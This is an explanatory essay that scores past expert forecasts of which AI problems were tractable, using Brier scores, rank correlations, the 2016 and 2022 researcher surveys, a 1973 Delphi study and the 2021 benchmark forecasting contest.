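# How accurate past expert judgments were about which AI problems were tractable

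## What it means to judge a problem tractable, and how such judgments are scored

To judge a problem tractable is to claim that a realistic amount of further work is likely to solve it within a stated time. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have made such judgments since the field began. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and form abstractions. Those problems took decades, but Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) point out in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the four men knew computers well, broke the problem into parts and had already solved problems that looked similar. Their estimate would have seemed the most reliable one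 available to an observer in 1955.

Judgments about tractability influence funding and careers, since few people want to spend ten years on an intractable problem. How far to trust these judgments depends on how accurate earlier ones were, which is harder to check than it sounds.

### Dates, probabilities and rankings

An expert who calls a problem tractable may be offering a date ("by 2030"), a probability by a date ("a 70% chance by 2030"), or a place in a ranking ("easier than translation"). Surveys often ask for the year by which success has a 50% chance. Asking instead for the chance of success by a given year should produce consistent answers, but the answers don't always match. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs an AI forecasting project, surveyed 352 AI researchers. As the essayist Scott Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, they gave 2020 as the 50% year for one image-classification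 task, but when asked for the chance of success by 2026, they also answered 50%. The wording of a date question mattered even more. The median year for machines to outdo human workers was 2061 when the question was about every task and 2138 when it was about every occupation. Alexander's explanation is that many respondents had never thought about the matter in those terms and made up an answer on the spot.

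A ranking can be correct even when the predicted dates are wrong. Suppose a researcher predicts that three problems will take 5, 10 and 20 years, and they take 10, 20 and 40. Every prediction is off by a factor of two, but the order is correct. The predictions would have helped someone decide which problem to start on, but misled someone who promised a funder results in five years. Conversely, if the predictions are 10, 11 and 12 years and the problems take 12, 11 and 10, no prediction is off by more than two years, but the order is reversed.

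None of the three forms specifies how much work people will do on the problem. If nobody tries to solve it, the fact that it remains unsolved is weak evidence that it is hard, and if a company spends a hundred times what anyone expected, an early solution does not show that it was easy. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish timelines, which give dates, from plans, which claim that a particular course of action will succeed if somebody takes it. A tractability judgment is closer to a plan. Most of the forecasts on record are timelines, so they combine a view of the problem's difficulty with a guess about how many people will work on it.

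The same paper distinguishes "grind", where hard work and resources will predictably solve the problem, from "insight", where someone must have a new idea. People can estimate how long grind will take fairly well, at least on projects they are not running. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. The paper illustrates this difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when the paper appeared in 2014.

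### Scoring

Scoring a forecast requires an event with a date. A milestone is a described task whose first achievement by an AI system can be dated, such as beating the best human players at a named game. Ordering accuracy is the extent to which the milestones experts judged easier were reached earlier, whatever the exact dates. It is usually measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. Unsolved problems are hard to rank because they have no solution date, but leaving them out removes cases where experts may have been far too optimistic.

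Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained 7% of the time when forecasters put the chance below 20%, and only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. In between, the frequency of rain rose steadily with the forecast. These forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones but were much too confident of rain.

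Brier's paper also introduced the score that now carries his name. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Take two forecasts, 0.9 for an event that happened and 0.2 for one that did not. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and their average is 0.025. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original formula adds up the gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and would give 0.05 for the same pair.)

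Squaring the errors means that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by stating something other than what they believe, which Brier worried they would do. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they state 0.7, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Stating 0.5 would give 0.25, and stating 1 would give 0.30.

A score means little without a baseline. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times out of ten. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, compared with 0.42 for stating a 30% chance of rain every time. Always stating 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which day to take an umbrella, so calibration alone is not enough. AI forecasts are also harder to score because the outcomes are not independent. Alexander's judges ruled that a single product, the chatbot ChatGPT, achieved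 five of the survey's milestones at once. A Brier score counts failing to foresee that one advance as five errors.

### Whose judgment

"Expert" can mean three kinds of people. Some work on the problem itself, so they know the most about it but also have the most at stake in whether it can be solved. Others work in the wider field. Grace's respondents, for example, had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, but a specialist in robot arms has no particular insight into whether a machine will soon write a history essay. The third group is generalist forecasters. The best of them, known as superforecasters, have a proven record of accurate forecasts but usually no specialist knowledge of the subject.

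Knowing a subject may not make someone good at forecasting it. Armstrong and colleagues cite research finding that expert performance depends more on the task than on the person. Experts do well where tasks repeat, problems break into parts and feedback comes quickly. Someone who predicts that a problem will take twenty years gets feedback once, after twenty years. In a collection of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, experts' dates varied about as much as non-experts'. Excluding predictions beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, was one of the more accurate critics of the early field, arguing in 1965 that the optimism of the time would fade.

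The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied the question at length in politics. His main finding, as he put it in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, was that political experts are seriously overconfident. But he and his co-authors complain in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done.

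In 2022 a forecasting tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects including AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions with known outcomes, and that no individual in either group beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. On four AI benchmark questions, however, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. One of these questions was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, which as single yes-or-no forecasts give Brier scores of about 0.84 and 0.95. The specialists were less wrong, but four questions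 is a small sample, and 0.84 is close to the worst possible score of 1.

### Metrics, benchmarks and fields without them

Those four questions could be asked because each had an agreed measure of success. A metric is an agreed number for measuring progress on a problem, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a metric for comparing systems. SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, is a set of software-repair tasks, and its metric is the share that a system completes correctly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* says that probably 5 to 10% of the benchmark's questions are flawed, so a perfect system might never reach 100%.

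Some fields are preparadigmatic, meaning that they have no shared theory, methods or standards for what counts as progress. The term goes back to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work. Before Newton, students of light had no such model. Some thought light was particles given off by objects, others thought it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and every writer had to build the subject again from its foundations. The study of electricity was in a similar state in the early eighteenth century. One group of researchers treated attraction as the basic phenomenon, another treated repulsion as equally basic, and a third started from the way electricity runs through conductors. Without a theory to pick out the important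 facts, all facts looked about equally relevant. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because the bouncing seemed mechanical rather than electrical. Preparadigmatic fields can still make discoveries (the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, came out of this period), but electricians did not agree on which experiments were worth doing until they had Benjamin Franklin's theory.

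Kuhn writes that a paradigm gives a scientific community, among other things, "a criterion for choosing problems that... can be assumed to have solutions". He calls these problems puzzles, and they also have rules for what counts as a solution. A jigsaw made of pieces drawn at random from two boxes is not a puzzle in this sense, and neither, in Kuhn's view, is a cure for cancer or a lasting peace, since nobody can be sure that a solution exists. Mature sciences seem to move so fast partly because their members work on problems "that only their own lack of ingenuity should keep them from solving". They tend to set aside other problems, including some that matter a great deal to society, as metaphysics or as another discipline's business. An expert's sense of what is tractable in a mature field therefore relies on the selection of problems the field has already made. An expert in a field that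 does not yet have a paradigm has no such selection to rely on, and may not even be able to say what a solution would look like.

### Reading the record

The forecasts people still quote are a biased sample of those experts made, because bad misses make better stories than quiet successes. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original sources and found that later accounts had exaggerated several famous forecasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article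 was unreliable (it called Alan Turing "Ronald"). Cautious forecasts from the same period get less attention. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% expected adult-level machine intelligence to be more than fifty years away.

For these reasons, a count of famous failures is a poor guide to how often experts fail, though some of the failures were real. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Muehlhauser adds that sceptics may have had less reason to write, and that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one much-used collection came from three groups of people. The same selection affects problems that were solved sooner than expected. AlphaGo, the program that beat a top human player at Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are famous partly because so many people had expected a longer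 wait.

The only safe evidence of what experts thought is what they wrote down before the event, because people often misremember their own forecasts. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) had Israeli students estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. This bias appeared in 67% of them after two weeks and in 84% after three to six months. It was much weaker for events they thought had not happened. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that many of Tetlock's political experts also misremembered their forecasts in this way. Forecasters' scoring of their own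 predictions is unreliable too. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess the predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made in 1999, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

Even then, somebody has to decide whether the event took place, and people can disagree about what counts as "solved". Kuhn gives an example from astronomy. For much of the eighteenth century nobody could derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some proposed changing the law of gravity at short distances, which would have replaced the puzzle with a different one. Others kept the laws as they were, and in 1750 one of them found out how to apply them successfully. Enthusiasts can similarly loosen an AI milestone by counting a demonstration under favourable conditions, and sceptics can tighten it by adding a requirement that nobody had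 mentioned. Alexander, who relied on judges to grade the 2016 survey, calls the dating of these achievements "hard and subjective". Questions written for forecasters are easier to judge, but some are still unclear. Of 111 AI questions that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from 2019, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 as clearly resolved by June 2023, though some of the others were not yet due. Verifiable problems leave the least room for argument, because a person or a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and reliably, as when a proof-checking program checks a proof written out in full.

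## Whether problems fell in the order that surveyed researchers predicted

Katja Grace's 2016 survey provides a test of whether experts rank AI problems correctly, because it collected machine-learning researchers' forecasts for 32 separate tasks and enough years have passed to check many of them. Most published forecasts about AI don't allow this comparison because they concern a single event, usually the arrival of human-level AI.

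### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. The invitation did not mention the subject, to avoid drawing replies mainly from people with strong opinions about the future of AI. Those who replied had spent a little less time in the field than those who did not (8.6 years on average, against 11.1), but the two groups came from much the same parts of the world. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), each person got a random selection of the questions, so each task's forecast comes from only 24 to 52 people.

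The tasks were harder than their short names suggest. AlphaGo had beaten a top Go player two months before the survey opened, so the Go task required a program to beat a top player after training on only as many games as a human champion has played, perhaps 50,000. The laundry task required a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. The Python task required a system to write concise, readable code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted.

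Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to. Their answers are therefore closer to judgments of tractability than most forecasts are, because they leave out guesses about how many people will work on the problem. The answers are also harder to check, since a task that no lab has attempted may have been feasible for years.

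Some respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two groups' answers often differed. For example, the median answer to the year question was that AI would have an even chance of composing a top-forty song in ten years, but the median answer for the chance of it happening within ten years was 27.5%. Grace and colleagues knew of no evidence about which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. By those averages, 20 of the 32 tasks had an even chance of being feasible within ten years, compared with 28 by the median answers to the year question alone.

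The choice of version affects the order of the tasks less. The medians from the year question are 4 years for beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, 10 for the Python task, 35 for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and 50 for proving theorems fit for top journals. The averaged figures are 3, 8.2, 33.8 and 43.4 years, respectively.

### Scoring the 32 forecasts

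Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, compared the answers to the year question with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, Levermore scored the probabilities the experts had given for each task being feasible within five and a half years. By a rough estimate, the experts had expected about nine of the tasks to be done. Levermore judged that ten were, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

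Levermore gave each task a probability by rounding down to the nearest one that the experts had stated. A task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%. Four tasks with even lower chances also counted as 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one, winning the World Series of Poker, at 90%. The Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

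The experts had the overall pace about right. If they had put every date 1.2 times further away, they would have scored 0.25, and at 1.5 times they would have scored 0.27 (the summary of Levermore's post gives 0.26). If they had put every date closer by the same factors, they would have scored 0.24 and 0.29, respectively.

To test whether the experts had the order right, Levermore randomly reassigned the same 32 forecasts among the tasks, and the score worsened from 0.213 to 0.31. This is direct evidence that the experts knew something about which tasks were easier, but it comes from a single shuffle that scored worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles, calculated from Levermore's table, is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. Giving every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.216, so the experts' knowledge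 of individual tasks gained them almost nothing over a correct guess about the overall pace.

Levermore warns that rounding down penalises the experts unfairly, but it makes little difference. Drawing a straight line between the stated dates and reading off the probability at five and a half years gives a score of 0.22. Individual verdicts matter more, because changing a task forecast at 10% from "not done" to "done" raises the score by 0.025. The first version of Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), gave the experts a score of 0.19. Levermore changed it to 0.21 after deciding that AI could, after all, explain its moves in computer games. The judges who graded the same list for Alexander also accepted that AI could write a good high-school history essay, which Levermore did not. Counting the essay as done would raise the experts' score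 to 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 for forecasting 28% for every task.

### Which tasks came out of order

Pairing each of Levermore's ten completed tasks with each of the 22 others gives 220 pairs. The experts expected the completed task first in 105 pairs and the other task first in 57. The remaining 58 were ties, mostly because 15 of the 32 tasks had a median forecast of exactly ten years.

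Of the 57 reversals, 54 involve the same fifteen tasks. Six had a median of ten years and were already done:

- writing Python code
- transcribing speech
- constructing a new view of a scene from a video
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining moves in a game

Nine tasks with median predictions between 4 and 8.5 years had not been done: Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, telephone banking, translation, the history essay, recognising an object from one picture, and Go with limited training. The other three reversals all involve Angry Birds.

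The experts expected AI to do the ten tasks that involved winning games or controlling robots sooner than the other 22, with a typical median forecast of 7 years compared with 10. But by February 2023, AI had done only one of those ten (poker) and nine of the rest. Levermore likewise concluded that text generation and coding had moved faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

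Part of the shortfall in games may reflect a lack of effort. After AlphaGo, a leading lab had little to gain from beating people at Angry Birds. If a lab could have done so within a year had it tried, the experts were right that the task was feasible, and Levermore was wrong to count it against them. Lack of effort is a weaker explanation for folding laundry, which has obvious commercial value.

The table compares some of these forecasts with the dates that Alexander's judges settled on, and includes the medians from a 2022 repeat of the survey. The judges gave their verdicts in 2023, and the last two rows reflect later results.

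| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
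| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

Alexander's judges gave completion dates for 11 of the 32 tasks. Among those 11, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order is 0.27, but it falls to −0.05 without poker, which was both expected first and solved first. Leaving out the unsolved tasks also makes the experts look more accurate, because it removes the cases where they were too optimistic, such as Angry Birds. If all 21 unsolved tasks are tied for last place, the correlation across the full list is 0.25.

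Since then, AI has done the two tasks that the researchers placed last. They gave the Putnam task only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2031, and AI systems could outscore the best human entrants years before that. They gave the theorem task a 10% chance by 2026, and AI now proves results well above the level it describes. (The full wording also asks the system to come up with the theorems itself, routinely and without help, so a strict judge might hold out for longer.)

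How much this affects the overall ranking depends on the 19 tasks that were still open when both gradings stopped in 2023. The correlation falls to 0.11 if all of them are still open, and rises to 0.36 if AI managed all of them before the two mathematical tasks and they count as tied. The true figure is probably in between. Translation and reading aloud have improved a great deal, and robots can now fold clothes, but the folding task also requires them to match a shop employee's speed. The correlation is low either way, and some reversals are already certain. AI managed simple Python code before both Angry Birds and laundry, although the experts had expected it four to six years after them.

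### Later rounds of the survey

If the researchers' forecasts reflected real knowledge of each problem, later panels should have forecast better, since they had seen more progress. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that respondents in a late-2019 round expected several near-term milestones sooner than earlier respondents had. That change is hard to interpret because, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* points out, many of the questions were reworded for the 2019 round, and rewording alone can shift answers a lot.

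The 2022 round is a better comparison because it kept almost all of the original wording. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. Their forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the panel's median date and none arrived on time or late. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey ended, met five milestones that the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

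Some of the milestones had already been reached when the researchers were surveyed. Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but the survey kept the poker question so that the two rounds would match, and the median answer was 2027. Respondents may have assumed that every milestone they were asked about was still in the future. That would not explain their answers about the ChatGPT milestones, which were just as wrong.

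The panel also predicted the order poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. The panel expected Angry Birds to be the first task solved.

Alexander suspects that respondents were mostly expressing how hard a task sounded, giving about three years for an easy-sounding task, five to ten for a middling one and about fifty for a very hard one, whatever the year of the survey. Platt's Law, a forecasting joke, is that human-level AI is always thirty years away. If forecasters had no new information, a task expected in 2026 should still be expected in 2026 when someone asks again six years later, but if they always gave the same number of years, the date would slip by six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two.

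The answers also bunch together. In 2022 the median forecast for half of the tasks was 2027, exactly five years away, and these tasks included both folding laundry and the Putnam competition. With half the tasks given the same date, the panel hardly ranked them. On this view, the 2016 panel predicted the overall pace well partly by luck, because the standard time spans happened to fit the next six years.

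The 2022 panel expected AI to solve mathematics problems much sooner than the earlier panel had. Its forecast was 24 years closer for the Putnam task and 29 years closer for the theorem task. Its Putnam median of 2027 was only slightly late, so it placed that problem far more accurately in the order. Most of the correction came only a few years before the problem was solved, which is late for anyone using such forecasts to choose what to work on.

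### An earlier survey, from 1973

AI researchers had ranked future products long before. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions of various intelligent machines would appear. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their own. An article by the same four researchers in IEEE Spectrum (1974), evidently about the same study, says that 41 experts took part and gives expected prototype dates for nine of the 21 products:

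- **Late 1970s:** a system that identifies people by voice, fingerprint or face.
- **About 1980:** a machine that takes spoken orders, an automatic medical diagnostician, a factory robot with hand-eye coordination, and a universal game player.
- **Early 1980s:** a robot tutor, and an "automated intelligence system" that monitors incoming data and draws conclusions from it.
- **Mid-1980s:** a talking typewriter, and computer-controlled artificial organs.

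Nine products spread over less than ten years are a weak test, but the typewriter and the game player can be compared with the later record. The talking typewriter was supposed to turn normal speech into text as accurately as a human typist. The 2016 survey included a similar task, with accents and background noise added, and Alexander's judges dated its achievement to 2022, nearly forty years after the experts' date. The universal game player was supposed to play chess, Go, bridge and other games at up to master level, and to learn new games the way a person does. No program beat a top professional at Go until AlphaGo, and learning a randomly chosen computer game within ten minutes was still on Alexander's list of unsolved tasks in 2023.

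The experts had therefore expected the game player about five years before the typewriter, but the typewriter came first. The 2016 panel made the same kind of mistake when it expected AI to master games before language tasks. One pair of loosely defined products is weak evidence, but it suggests that the error is not limited to one generation of researchers.

Firschein and colleagues warn in their article that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later. They also report that participants judged their own expertise poorly. Specialists rated themselves modestly and novices rated themselves too highly, so most people ended up as "moderately expert" and the study could not give the specialists' answers the extra weight they deserved. Answering all three rounds took about five hours, and some participants who disliked the method replied half-heartedly.

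Researchers were more cautious about human-level AI than about these products. According to Muehlhauser, only 27% of respondents to the 1972 poll of computer scientists, which the 1973 paper reprinted, expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years.

### Whether experts did better than laypeople

Even a weak expert ranking could be better than a layperson's, but Levermore had no laypeople's forecasts of the 32 tasks to compare with the experts', so the survey doesn't show whether the experts did better. For several years, the best-known evidence on this question was *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Both groups most often chose a date 15 to 25 years away.

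The conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts, only one recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how people had reached their dates. This label covered experts who gave a bare opinion and laypeople who cited experts, but not experts who offered a model or an argument. It applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, exactly the numbers of "experts" and "non-experts" in the paper. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had each made several predictions and appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

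The 2014 paper by Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh found that the dates predicted by experts and non-experts varied about equally. It also used a collection of 95 predictions and probably contains the same error, so that comparison is not good evidence either.

After the correction, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | Dates 10 to 25 years away | Dates more than 75 years away |
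|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people outside the field expected human-level AI to arrive much later than insiders did. This does not show that insiders know more, because people who think human-level AI is close have more reason to work on it, and their optimism may have led them into the field.

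In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected machines to outdo people at every task, but the region where the researcher had been an undergraduate did. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. A gap that large between equally qualified people suggests that such forecasts depend to a large extent on things other than technical knowledge.

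## Forecasts made by extending benchmark scores

The respondents to Grace's surveys had little to judge by except how hard each task sounded. With a benchmark, forecasters can also extend the trend in past scores. This method, called trend extrapolation, is easy to check by comparing the best published score on the chosen date with the predicted range.

### From past scores to a probability distribution

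The forecaster fits a line to past record scores and extends it to the target date to get a central estimate. A rising straight line eventually passes 100%, the maximum possible score, so many forecasters assume an S-curve instead, which rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. They can do this by converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), extending a straight line through the converted scores, and converting back.

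One example is MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. In August 2021 the best system scored 6.9%, which is −2.60 in log-odds. Forecasters in a contest that opened that month expected 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023 and 52% by June 2025. In log-odds, these forecasts are −1.93, −1.32 and 0.08, close to a straight line rising by 0.7 a year, though the forecasters may not have calculated them this way.

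The forecaster also needs a range. If past scores typically missed the trend line by 0.3 in log-odds, a bell curve of that width gives a 90% chance that the June 2022 score will be between 8% and 19%. The range should widen for later dates, because even a small error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate each year.

This procedure is unreliable with few data points. MATH was only months old and few models had attempted it, so there was barely a trend to extend and no scatter from which to estimate the forecast's width. The procedure also can't predict when someone will find a better method, because the old scores reflect only the progress that existing methods made. Bell curves make both problems worse because they assign almost no probability to large misses. In the example above, a score of 50% would be more than six typical misses above the line.

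A forecaster who lacks data on one benchmark can use the score histories of others. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. That is a single case picked with hindsight, but a forecaster who had looked at several such histories would probably have predicted a much wider range of scores for MATH.

### The contest of 2021

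Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose group had released MATH, commissioned the contest through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. The 60 to 70 participants forecast the best published score each June from 2022 to 2025 on MATH and three other benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional exams. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise the action in a short video. The fourth benchmark measured adversarial robustness, the percentage of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, that a system still labels correctly after they have been slightly altered to cause errors.

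| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which the forecasters overestimated progress. The error was small and within the range they had thought plausible, so this round alone was weak evidence that robustness was unusually hard.

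The MATH forecast was much further off. The forecasters expected a gain of 5.8 points, but the actual gain was 43.4, which brought the record close to their forecast for 2025. Nearly all of the gain came from Minerva, a Google language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Google published the result on the last day the forecast covered. The record had been about 7% until then, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, their forecast would have been nearly six points too high.

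The paper that introduced MATH also extrapolated from benchmark scores. Accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and the paper concluded that substantial progress would need new algorithms if the trend continued. It may well have been right about size, but better methods arrived in little more than a year. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

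### Why the ranges were too narrow

Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the benchmarks were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss at least two of the four about one time in twenty. But language models hold the records on both MATH and MMLU, so the two misses are related and are weaker evidence of poor calibration than two independent misses would be.

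Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained that the limits seemed arbitrary and wanted to make all his ranges much wider. But he thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made without the limit. On MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that the result would have fallen inside the 90% range without the limit.

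Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast of the 2026 MATH score from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, which used software that didn't limit the width of its forecast. Minerva's score of 50.3% in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance of a higher score by 2026. The interface therefore explains some of the overconfidence, but not why the central estimates were so low.

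The prize money may also have played a part. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years, or roughly $20 per person per question.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, because the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had struck him as surprisingly high and he considered himself more optimistic than most of his colleagues. This was a guess, since nobody had recorded the researchers' predictions, and the next round gave him reason to revise it.

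### Later rounds, and the robustness score

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the best scores reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range predicted by Hypermind's forecasters, even though they had an extra month of information. At one point their central estimate was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt calculated would already result from combining the advantages of two existing models.

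Besides using the trend, Steinhardt had listed ways the MATH score might improve and how many points each could add. Better ways of combining a model's repeated answers might add 8, more training on mathematics 5, and better step-by-step reasoning 3 to 5. Allowing for some of these not happening, he could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The actual gain was 18 by Steinhardt's count, but he attributed most of it to GPT-4 being a larger and better-trained model, and another 8 points to training on worked solutions. He had forgotten that new models would have more training data, and that a new record-holder might be worse than the old one in some respects. His total was thus more accurate than his reasoning. Unlike a line through past scores, though, such a list lets a forecaster find out which assumption failed.

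*Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) compares the 2021 forecasts for the four benchmarks in June 2024 with the records at the time. The best robustness score was 73.7%, against a forecast of 81%, so the shortfall had grown from 3.8 points to 7.3. Video recognition had also fallen behind its forecast, at 77.5% against 83%. Scores on the text benchmarks were far above the forecasts, with MATH at 87.9% against 32% and MMLU at 90% against 68%. By 2025 models were scoring over 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, against a forecast of 52%.

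Robustness did improve, by about seven points in two years, but the forecasters had expected more than ten. It is also the only one of the four benchmarks that fell short in both 2022 and 2024, so bad luck is a less likely explanation. Making models correct on ordinary inputs does little to stop an attacker who is searching for the exceptions. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, still describes adversarial robustness as not improving much, and attributes practical gains to separate safeguard models. That judgment is about AI systems generally rather than CIFAR-10, but it is consistent with the shortfall.

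Lack of effort is a better explanation for the video result, because attention shifted to language models after 2021. The same shift may have helped the text benchmarks. A forecast of a benchmark score also always includes a guess about spending, even when nobody states it. A reader of the 2024 essay suggested that the forecasters had expected companies to invest less than they did, in which case progress per dollar might have been slower than the forecasters expected. Neither the reader nor the essay's author had data to settle this.

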